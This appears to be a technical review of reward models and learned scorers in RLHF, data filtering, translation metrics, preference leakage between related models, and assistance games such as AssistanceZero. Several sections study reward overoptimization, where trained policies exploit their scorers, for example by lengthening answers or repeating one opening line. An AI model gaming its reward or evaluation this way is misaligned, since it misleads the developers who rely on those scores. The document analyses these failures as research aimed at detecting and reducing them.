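Across the scorers that Lai and colleagues tested, the share of judgments with both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated with the policies' results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy alone correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. The higher figures probably overstate how well the measure would work elsewhere, because there were few scorers and they included the ones that Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on it. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini.

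*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) compares scorers that reason before giving a verdict with scorers that give only the verdict. On fixed pairs of stories, the scorers that reasoned were more accurate at every size tested. The researchers then trained policies with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two new stories, the scorer picks one and the policy learns from the choice. In seven of eight matched settings, the less accurate, verdict-only scorers produced policies with higher peak ratings. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, and in five of the eight settings the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

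Training a scorer for longer had a similar effect. One reasoning scorer's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy. Policies trained with reasoning scorers also lost more of their gains by the end of training, falling an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for the other policies.

This result does not show that reasoning makes a scorer worse for training, because the researchers also trained the two kinds of scorer differently, using reinforcement learning for the reasoning scorers and imitation for the verdict-only ones. The gold standard was a verdict-only model too, so it may have rated policies trained with similar scorers too highly. When the researchers asked a different language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the verdict-only side in 42, too close to half to show which was better.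 Highly rated policies could also write repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line.

Larger scorers generally did better, even among those larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only scorer with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1488 to 1719. The study did not test best-of-n, so it is unclear whether the more accurate reasoning scorers would have been better at selecting answers.

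### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

Developers could avoid some failed runs if they could predict how a policy would react to a change in its reward model. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, from November 2026, tests a simple method. The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and new reward models. For any feature $f$ of an answer, such as its length, the forecast change in the feature's average is

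$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the new score minus the old one and $\kappa$ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to gain more from the change.

For example, suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, with lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the new reward model changes their scores by 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The covariance of length and score change is 25, so answers should get longer. If the same answers have 2, 0, 2 and 0 headings, the covariance of heading count and score change is −0.1, so answers should have fewer headings. The forecast depends on the policy's own answers, so developers have to repeat it for each policy.

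The researchers made eight altered reward models that gave more or less credit for headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained six policies with each of these and with an unaltered control, for 54 runs in total, and fixed their forecasts beforehand. Under two alterations, answers grew so long that many hit the length limit, and the researchers excluded those runs by a rule set in advance. In the remaining runs, the forecasts agreed across all six policies on the direction of 20 changes, and all 20 were correct. The forecasts also explained 82% of the variation in how much headings, lists and length changed.

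Quality was harder to forecast. The researchers measured the gap between the reward model's score and a gold reward from two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast put the six altered reward models in almost the right order by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The actual order of the reward models had also reversed by then, so a developer who chose between them after a 30-step trial would have chosen badly. Policies that moved furthest from their starting point tended to do worst, but a follow-up test did not confirm that distance was the cause.

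The forecasts stayed accurate for longer when the researchers replaced the reward model with a better one, as a developer normally would. With all three replacements they tried, the gap shrank and the gold reward rose. The order of the three was still the same at step 200. One replacement was based on Llama, while the policy and the original reward model were based on Qwen. It improved the policy, but less than a Qwen-based replacement trained on the same number of pairs, which is consistent with the lineage finding.

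Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence and acted like stopping the training early, though they warned that this might depend on the settings. The 2026 study also found that a heavier penalty hardly changed how fast the policy first responded to a new reward model, but made the response level off sooner and lower.

### Why Rufus-Air's borrowed checkpoint worked

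In the RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's developers used a public reward model derived from Qwen3-8B to train a policy from the GLM family, which Malik and colleagues advise against. The policy improved, even though the two models differ much more in lineage than Tulu and Llama do.

The two results are compatible because Malik and colleagues compared reward models from different lineages on the same policy, while the Rufus-Air developers compared one policy before and after training. A reward model built from GLM might therefore have done even better. The Rufus-Air result shows only that a mismatch in lineage doesn't always prevent improvement.

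They also tested the checkpoint on their own policy before relying on it. The trial with HelpSteer3's prompts gave poor results, and if they had used only those prompts, they might have reported that reuse had failed.

The goals also differed. Rufus-Air's RLHF stage was mainly meant to improve chat, while Malik and colleagues averaged scores on nine tasks covering a wider range of abilities. A reward model that improved chat but harmed other skills would have looked worse in their test.

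The training algorithm may also have helped, because GRPO rescales rewards, which offsets scores that are too narrowly spread, and PPO has no such step. GRPO might have avoided the failures with Llama-based reward models if narrow scores caused them, but rescaling would not have helped if those models were rewarding the wrong features. Repeating the PPO runs with GRPO would help distinguish these two explanations.

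The PPE experiment also suggests that lineage matters less in some kinds of training. Its policy was a Llama model, but a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family produced a better policy than Skywork-Llama-8B. The experiment used DPO, which uses only the order of the scores, and the reward models ranked a fixed set of answers once. In PPO, the policy can keep searching for answers that an unrelated reward model overrates.

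For best-of-n, a developer can reasonably choose a public checkpoint by its benchmark score. For reinforcement learning, it is safer to first run a trial with the checkpoint on the actual policy and prompts and check the results with an independent judge. The trial should be longer than 30 steps, since the ranking of the reward models in the forecasting study had reversed by step 200.

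## Experiments on filtering data and grading results with the same scorer

Most of the experiments so far used a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt. Filtering data also requires deciding which examples are good enough to keep across many different prompts. A separate problem can arise in evaluation when developers grade a system with the scorer they used to build it. Few experiments test filtering and grading with conventional reward models. The evidence comes mainly from LLM judges of coding agents and from machine translation, where researchers already use learned quality metrics to filter data, choose translations and rank systems.

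### Ranking and filtering software projects

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* tests LLM judges on large programming tasks, where a coding agent builds a whole software project from a written specification. The judge, also an agent, turns the specification into a checklist, inspects and runs the code, and gives an overall score. A score of 8 or more counts as a pass.

To check the judges, the team collected up to four projects for each of 104 tasks, written by models from several developers, and ran the original software's tests on every project. The table compares four judges with the test results. Kendall's τ is 1 if a judge orders every pair of projects for the same task correctly, and about 0 if it guesses. The last three columns give the mean test score of the projects each judge would keep at a given threshold, with the number of projects in brackets.

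| Judge | Picks the best project | Kendall's τ | Keep 8 or more | Keep 9 or more | Keep 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.579 | 0.615 (139) | 0.652 (81) | 0.721 (30) |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.553 | 0.595 (129) | 0.683 (52) | 0.795 (19) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.493 | 0.610 (133) | 0.640 (65) | 0.753 (20) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.420 | 0.611 (118) | 0.671 (61) | 0.719 (18) |

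Qwen 3.7 Plus was much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at picking the best project, but the projects it kept at the pass mark of 8 had a slightly lower mean test score. The Qwen team concludes that a model that ranks well does not necessarily filter well. The recipe and contract example showed how this can happen when scores aren't comparable across prompts.

The gap of 0.016 between the two judges is small, though. Even if individual test scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the mean of 120 projects would have a standard error of about 0.018, which is larger than the gap. The judges' order also reverses at thresholds of 9 and 10. A safer conclusion is that the judge that ranked much better did not filter visibly better at the threshold the team used. Claude Opus 4.7, the best ranker, was also the best filter at that threshold. It kept the most projects, and those projects had the highest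 mean score.

Comparing judges at the same threshold also does not separate strictness from accuracy. With a threshold of 10, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept 19 projects and Claude Opus kept 30, so some of Qwen's higher average may come from stricter scoring. Having each judge keep the same number of projects would be a fairer test.

The judge's accuracy also depended on its instructions. Early judges often read code without running it, fixed bugs before grading, or excused failed tests. Over several revisions of the instructions, a Qwen judge's accuracy at picking the best project rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, then fell to 59.6% when the team added an even longer list of rules. The best instructions for ranking weren't the best at every score cutoff. Projects that the judge scored 9 or more had a mean test score of 0.624 under those instructions and 0.725 under the first revision, although these averages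 cover only 22 and 30 projects.

### The trade between quality and quantity

For Claude Opus, raising the filtering threshold from 8 to 10 increased the mean test score from 0.615 to 0.721 but removed more than three-quarters of the projects. A developer with many candidates for each task can discard some good ones without much harm and should worry mainly about accepting bad ones, but a developer with few candidates also needs to avoid rejecting good ones.

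The Qwen team measured the effect on a trained model. They had an in-house model build projects from specifications, then used simple rules to remove broken or empty results, leaving 19,050 examples. The same model graded these examples, and the team kept those that scored 8 or more, about half. They trained Qwen 3.6 Turbo separately on this filtered half, on a random sample of the same size and on all the examples. Before training, Qwen 3.6 Turbo scored 11.41 on the team's coding evaluation.

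| Training data | Examples | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 (step 426) | |
| Filtered half | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 (step 426) | |
| All examples | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

The model trained on filtered data finished 1.91 points ahead of the one trained on the random sample. Random data alone added 10.2 points over the original model, so most of the improvement did not come from the judge. Training on all the examples gave the highest score but took about 40% more steps. Filtering is therefore most useful when training compute is limited.

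Even the 1.91-point gain is uncertain. The model trained on all the examples dropped 2 points between steps 300 and 450 and then rose 3.6, so the gap between the models trained on the two smaller datasets is within the range of fluctuations in a single run.

On web design tasks, the team filtered four candidate pages per prompt with a judge that operates each page in a browser. An intermediate Qwen model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 after training on the selected pages. Using human graders makes the evaluation more independent of the judge, but the team reports no comparison with randomly selected pages, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

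Tests of a simpler web design judge, which was given only code and screenshots, showed that grading whole models is a separate skill from grading single answers. Qwen3.6-Max's ranking of eight models had a correlation of 0.905 with the human ranking, compared with 0.810 for Qwen3.7-Plus. But Qwen3.6-Max matched human judgments less often on individual contests, 34–36% of the time compared with 40–41% for Qwen3.7-Plus.

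### Metric interference in translation

Machine translation has its own learned scorers, including COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the source text and a human reference. CometKiwi, a related network, doesn't use a reference, so its inputs correspond to a reward model's prompt and answer. Older metrics, such as chrF and BLEU, count how many short sequences of characters or words a translation shares with the reference.

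In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for using the same metric, or related ones, both to shape a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct if the metric is used to choose among the system's outputs when a user makes a request, and indirect if it affects the system's weights, for example by filtering the training data.

The experiment on indirect interference compared four versions of Gemma-2B, a small language model, each trained on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample, and the other three used the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. The three sets selected with these metrics overlapped little. The table gives results for English-to-Chinese translation. Lower MetricX scores are better.

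| Data chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each of the three filtering metrics gave its best score to the model trained on the data it had selected, so a developer could make any of them look like the best filter by also using it for evaluation. But filtering scored better than random sampling on nearly all the metrics, and training on the data chosen by CometKiwi improved the scores on every metric for all the language pairs tested. These results are fairly strong evidence that filtering helped, but weak evidence about which filter was best.

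Direct interference had a larger effect. In this experiment, Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, generated 20 candidates for each source text. Minimum Bayes risk decoding then selected the candidate with the best average COMET score when the other candidates were used as references. Compared with Tower's ordinary output, the mean COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8 and BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. MetricX and xCOMET scores improved, but scores on BLEURT, another neural metric, fell slightly.

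LLM judges behaved the same way. When the judge Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

These disagreements don't prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference and score unfairly low on chrF. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared changes in the scores of individual translations. When they compared a larger and a smaller Tower model, neither of which used a metric to choose its output, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. When outputs were chosen using COMET, COMET scores still rose by almost 2 points on average for translations whose chrF score stayed the same. About a third of the translations accounted for the distortion.

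### Comparison with human scores

Human ratings from the 2024 edition of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, showed the same distortion. One entrant, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, had used COMET to choose its output. Pombal and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, which people had rated best for English to Chinese.

One analysis compared Tower and GPT-4 with the same four competitors, none of which had used COMET, by plotting the difference in COMET score against the difference in human score for each translation. At the same difference in human score, COMET tended to give Tower a larger advantage than it gave GPT-4. Tower and GPT-4 differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of selection. But the competition's results fit the same explanation, since automatic metrics placed Tower first for every language pair and human raters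 did not.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably lower than the top systems. Interference would produce this pattern, although the rankings alone cannot establish the cause.

The organizers had already warned about interference when they released the automatic rankings. They averaged three trained metrics and two LLM judges to reduce it. However, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the trained metrics are often highly correlated and that some entrants had used the LLM-judging method as a reward model. The organizers also supplied CometKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data, and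 a larger CometKiwi model was one of the metrics in the automatic ranking.

For English to Egyptian Arabic, all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher. The average hid this disagreement, placing Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini eighth. In the human evaluation across languages, Gemini was the best system overall.

### Why a related metric does not cure the bias

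Developers often try to avoid interference by selecting with one metric and evaluating with another. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. Neural translation metrics often have similar designs and training data. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, COMET and BLEURT scores had a correlation of 0.75 across individual translations. When translations were selected with BLEURT, their COMET scores were still too high relative to chrF, though by less than when they were selected with COMET. Public reward models with a shared lineage carry the same risk.

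Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It trains a regression model on translations from a system that did not use COMET, to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics. It then applies this model to the affected system's translations and replaces their real COMET scores with the predicted ones. Suppose translations with a certain combination of other scores usually get 86 from COMET. If COMET gives 88 to a translation with the same combination from the affected system, the corrected score is 86.

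They tested the correction on comparisons between Tower and the other systems in the 2024 competition. They measured soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 when a metric agrees with people about both which system is better and how certain the difference is.

| Metric | All comparisons | High-quality systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
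| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Switching from COMET to either of the other neural metrics brought no improvement, even though COMET had chosen Tower's translations. The correction made almost no difference overall and helped only slightly among the best systems. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656, which is more promising, but it was the best of 18 versions compared on the same data. The correction depends on the other metrics being less distorted than COMET, and it cannot remove an error that all the metrics share.

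### Preference leakage between related models

LLM judges can favor models trained on the judge's own outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

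The preference leakage score measures how much more often a judge chooses its own student than another judge does. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives student $i$. For judges 1 and 2, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{11}-A_1}{A_1}+\frac{W_{22}-A_2}{A_2}\right), \qquad A_1=\frac{W_{11}+W_{12}}{2},\quad A_2=\frac{W_{22}+W_{21}}{2}.$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. If the judges agree completely, it is zero.

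With Mistral-7B as the student, the average score on two benchmarks was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen-2.5-14B students gave similar results for the same pairs, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. Every large effect involved Gemini, so the size of the bias depends on the pair. A score near zero means that two judges agree, but they could still share a bias that people would not accept.

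Li and colleagues then took GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting pair and varied both how the data generator was related to the judge and how the Mistral student learned.

| Relationship or method | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model generates and judges | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, but a different series | 2.8% |
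| Same model, with DPO on its preferences | 5.2% |
| Same model, with examples in the prompt only | −2.7% |

The DPO result is the most relevant to reward models because the large models chose between existing answers instead of writing answers for the student to copy. Leakage was much smaller with DPO but did not disappear. Leakage also grew steadily with the share of synthetic data in the training set, with no clear safe level.

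The students seem to pick up a recognizable style. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell with 82.4% accuracy which of three models had trained a student. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic features, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Paraphrasing did not help on a separate set of comparisons with human labels. GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student more often than it wrongly rejected one, by a difference of 17.8 before any correction and 18.7 after paraphrasing. A calibration method that adjusts the scores using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3.

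A student may inherit its teacher's values as well as its style. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares students whose teachers had different value preferences and supplied only labels for ordinary tasks. The students took on their teachers' preferences in every setting. A judge with values similar to the teacher's might therefore favor the student even if the student has no distinctive writing style.

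### How closely these scorers resemble reward models

Translation metrics such as CometKiwi closely resemble reward models, since both are networks trained to predict human judgments. *Remedy* (2025) trains a translation metric by applying reward modeling to human preferences. The interference results should therefore apply fairly well to reward models, and they are consistent with the overoptimization curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured for them.

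The filtering results are less transferable. Translation is a narrow task, many of its metrics learn from numerical ratings, and the coding judges had a written description of the pass mark. Reward models trained only on preference pairs have no such fixed standard for their scores, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test is better evidence about them.

General LLM judges also differ from scalar reward models in that they can write the training data as well as score it, and much of the preference leakage comes from students imitating that writing. Judges trained specifically for scoring are closer to reward models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with 1.7-billion-parameter judges all eventually got very high scores from their own judges. A much larger judge gave very low scores to the policies trained with judges that didn't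 reason before scoring. Policies trained with reasoning judges also got worse, but less severely.

### Safeguards for evaluation

The simplest precaution is to keep the scorer that shaped a system out of its final evaluation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one CometKiwi model only to select translations, then evaluates them with five other metrics, including chrF++ and MetricX, and with human raters for English to Japanese. Metrics of different kinds are more informative than additional neural metrics from related families. If the metrics disagree, the developer should report this, since an average could hide it.

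For LLM judges, the leakage results support using a judge from a different family than the model that generated the training data. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to label training data for a search system and another to evaluate it. Under the second judge, a small model scored 0.771 and the larger model that trained it scored 0.577, possibly because the larger model had learned the first judge's quirks. The paper acknowledges that separating the judges does not remove overlap in pretraining data.

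Human ratings remain the best protection, and a developer doesn't need them for every answer. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine a small human-rated sample with a large number of automatic scores. Let $\Delta Y$ be the human score difference between two systems on one text, and $\Delta F$ the metric's score difference. With $L$ human-rated texts and $U$ others, the estimated difference between the systems is

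$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}}\Delta F + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}}\big(\Delta Y-\lambda\,\Delta F\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give the metric. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the metric gives system A an average lead of 3 points on the unrated texts. On the rated texts, it gives A a lead of 3.2 points, but people give A a lead of only 1. The metric has overstated the lead by 2.2 points, so the corrected estimate is 0.8.

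In tests that repeatedly sampled from six WMT datasets, 95% confidence intervals based on an LLM judge's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined method's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the human ratings alone. The share of human ratings the method saves is roughly the square of the correlation between $\Delta Y$ and $\Delta F$, so a correlation of 0.6 would save about 36%.

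This method should also work for a metric that helped build one of the systems, as long as the human-rated texts are a random sample of the test set. Interference may weaken the metric's correlation with human ratings and reduce the savings, but the human ratings correct the metric's average bias. With very few rated texts, the standard statistical test can be overconfident, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi find that a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, is more reliable.

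## Whether assistance games produce anything reusable

A joint assistance policy gives only $\pi_R(a^R \mid h)$, the probability of the assistant's next action $a^R$ after a history $h$ of states and actions. By itself, it cannot rank another system's answers, filter a dataset or provide scores for a leaderboard.

A developer could look up the probability that the policy gives to another system's action, but this may reveal very little, because a policy can identify the best action without ranking the rest. In Rohin Shah's pie example, an optimal robot starts with the crust with probability 1 and asks Alice about the filling later. Suppose one other robot proposes baking an apple pie immediately and another proposes throwing out the flour. The policy gives both actions a probability of 0, even though the apple pie has a one in three chance of being right and throwing out the flour has none.

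### What each use would require

To train another policy by reinforcement learning, a developer needs a reward for whatever that policy does. To provide that reward, the assistant would have to expose its belief about what the person wants and the rule that turns a goal and an action into a reward. The developer would also need a simulated person, because the new policy's actions change what the person does next. Imitation requires less, because a student could learn from the assistant's action probabilities, just as NVIDIA's student models learned from a teacher's token probabilities.

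Best-of-n sampling needs a value for each candidate action. This value, $Q(h,a)$, is the total reward that the assistant expects if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its own policy. If the right pie earns 1 and anything else earns 0, making the crust has a value of 1, baking an apple pie has a value of 1/3 and throwing out the flour has a value of 0. A belief about the filling is not enough to get this order, because the immediate expected reward is 0 for the crust and 1/3 for the apple pie, so best-of-n would choose the apple pie if it used only that reward. The values also depend on this assistant finishing the job. For a robot that can't ask questions, making the crust is worth only 1/3.

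Rejection-sampling fine-tuning could use the same values to choose training examples. A developer could also skip the scoring and train a new policy on the assistant's actions, but the new policy would mostly copy the assistant.

Data filtering is harder because the assistant learns a person's goals from that person's behavior. A chat log may contain follow-up messages that show what the user wanted, but an old web page usually has no record of its readers. The assistant's value estimates would also be misleading because they predict future reward. In a building game that gives a point for each correct block, a house missing 100 blocks has a potential value of 100, while a nearly finished one might have a value of 5. A filter that kept the highest values would keep the least finished houses. The developer would need a score for the work already done, on a scale comparable between people.

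For evaluation, the assistant would have to score finished work against the person's goal. Researchers need a learned scorer only if they don't already know that goal. In that case, they could use the assistant's belief about the goal to grade work other than the assistant's own. A robot that wrongly concluded that Alice wants cherry pie would give its own cherry pie a high score, which is an extreme case of metric interference.

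### How AssistanceZero predicts the goal

Acting well in an assistance game requires information about the person's reward, so a developer might be able to extract that information and build a scorer from it. AssistanceZero (Laidlaw et al., 2025) makes this unusually easy because it explicitly predicts the person's goal.

In the game, a person and an assistant build a house on a Minecraft grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each location holds one of ten block types, counting air, and there are more than 20,000 possible actions. Only the person sees the target house. Placing or removing a block correctly earns both players a point, and doing so incorrectly loses them one. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work, so an assistant can't list the goals and update the probability of each.

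The researchers first tried PPO. Their basic PPO assistant built none of the house, and the best of many variants built 7%. They suggest that PPO struggled because it had to learn from one noisy reward both to predict the goal and to act on that prediction. Most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it learns to place hardly any.

AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible continuations before each move. In an assistance game, the program can't simulate a continuation without guessing the hidden goal and the person's next action. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that reads the history and has four outputs, called heads:

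- **The policy head** gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- **The value head** predicts the total future reward.
- **The goal head** gives, for each location, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- **The human-action head** predicts what the person will do next.

During training, the program runs 100 simulations before each action. In each one it picks a promising action for the assistant, samples an action for the person from the human-action head, and works out the resulting state. It then calculates the expected reward,

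$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $\theta$ is a possible goal, $\hat p$ is the goal head's prediction and $h'$ is the history including the new actions. Suppose the goal head gives an 80% chance that an empty location should hold stone and a 20% chance that it should stay empty. Placing stone there has an expected reward of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The program repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not yet simulated, and the value head estimates the reward from there on. Actions that do well in early simulations get more of the later ones, and the program favors the actions it has simulated most.

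After each batch of games, the policy head learns to match the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that followed. The human-action head learns from the person's actions, and the goal head learns from the true house, with the loss $-\log \hat p(\theta \mid h)$. The researchers can supply this label because they chose the house, whereas a reward model usually has to learn from people's judgments.

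The goal head tended to overfit to the latest houses, so the researchers penalised large changes in its predictions. Without that penalty, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25% to 18%.

These training games used a simulated person. To create it, the researchers recorded 18 games with five people, trained a network to imitate them, and combined the network with a planning method called piKL so that the simulated person built houses at a human pace. The table compares assistants in games with this simulated person.

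| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Pretrained to predict the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had an advantage here because it had trained with the same simulated person. But it also did well with 16 real participants, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. With AssistanceZero's help, they needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. The comparison did not include an assistant trained with full RLHF, so it doesn't show whether assistance games work better than RLHF.

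In another test, the assistant did just as well without search, using only the policy head. Much like a reward model in RLHF, the goal head therefore helps train the policy, and the developer can then switch it off.

### Using the goal predictor elsewhere

Within Minecraft, the goal head could probably already serve as a reward model for some purposes. A developer could give it the history of a game and use the expected-reward formula to score a block that another assistant placed. The developer could then use the score to train that assistant or to identify useful actions in recorded games. The goal head and value head together could also rank candidate actions for best-of-n.

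Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the goal head can score another system. Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with simulated people it hadn't trained with, but that only tests whether the policy transfers. A simple experiment would be to have the fine-tuned assistant propose several actions, use AssistanceZero's heads to select one, and count how many blocks in the finished house match the hidden target. That count would measure quality independently of the scorer.

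The goal head might do badly even in that test. It was trained on games in which AssistanceZero was the assistant, and a person working with a clumsier assistant would spend more time correcting mistakes. The head's predictions could be wrong for those unfamiliar histories, just as a reward model's scores can be wrong for answers from an unfamiliar policy. The head predicts block types, so it has no use outside Minecraft. A developer could reuse the method for essays or computer programs, but would have to train a new predictor.

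The researchers reused their models of people. One model generated 10,000 games for pretraining the baseline assistants, and the models also served as partners for training and testing assistants. Of the eight models they compared, a pure imitator predicted real people's actions most accurately, but models that combined imitation with planning generally produced better assistants. Reward models can show a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness for training.

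Laidlaw and colleagues outline a game for language models in which one model plays a user with a task and another plays the assistant. At the end of the conversation, a separate LLM judge, which has the task description, assesses whether the assistant has completed the task. The developer therefore needs a reusable scorer before the game starts. The same judge could pick answers or evaluate other assistants on any task with a written description. For programming, hidden test cases, which are also reusable, could replace the judge.

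### What separating learning from acting loses

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues that a system loses useful abilities if one module works out what a person wants and another acts on the result. One of these abilities is planning around an answer that the robot doesn't have yet, as in the paper's pie example.

Shah gave Chauhan two more examples. A new household robot might ask when its owner likes to have dinner, then what color the owner would paint the house, then where the owner would hide if Martians landed. All three answers would tell it something about the owner's preferences, but a robot that considers what it is likely to do next can leave the last two questions for later. For instance, if asking carries a penalty of 0.05, and the answer would be worth 1 in a situation with a 2% chance of arising, asking now loses 0.03 on average.

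In the other example, the robot sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie and fetches a mixing bowl. A system with separate modules could watch the person bake and help the next time, but it could not learn and help during the same task. According to Shah, alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting does not solve the problem, because the modules still don't communicate while planning.

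Reward learning is formally a special case of assistance in which all the communication happens before the robot acts. An optimal assistance policy therefore can't do worse than an optimal system with separate modules for learning the reward and choosing actions. But this argument applies only to optimal agents, and finding an optimal assistance policy is usually intractable because the assistant has to track a probability for every reward function the person might have.

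The argument also applies less directly to reward models than it may seem. It depends on whether the deployed system separates learning from acting, whereas developers normally use a reward model during training. A reward model that scored whole conversations could reward an assistant for asking a useful question, and the policy could learn to ask. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF data usually compares conversations that differ only in the last message. A clarifying question then gets little credit for the better answer it makes possible later.

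Separately learned preferences can also be useful within an assistance game. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, infers preferences from how people have left their surroundings. A robot that only maximised the inferred reward would tend to leave everything as it was. Shah therefore proposes using these preferences as the robot's initial belief in an assistance game, so that the robot can update that belief as it interacts with the person.

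### Assistants without an explicit goal predictor

Many assistance policies would be harder to separate into reusable parts than AssistanceZero. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a simulated person repeatedly suggests one of several options whose average rewards are unknown, and the robot chooses which to take. The person sees each result and gradually learns which option is best. The robot is a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and it outputs only a probability for each option.

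Lawrence Chan, one of the researchers, explains in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that the network tracks its beliefs implicitly. An explicit version would have to hold a probability distribution over the person's uncertain beliefs. The policy doesn't provide a score directly, but researchers could train a second network to read the robot's beliefs from its internal state, since they know the true rewards in a simulation.

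Any belief recovered from the robot would also depend on its assumptions about people. Someone ordering durian for the first time may be finding out whether they like it, but a robot that assumes people already know their tastes would take the order as evidence that they like durian. In the experiments, robots that ignored the person's learning sometimes did worse than no robot at all.

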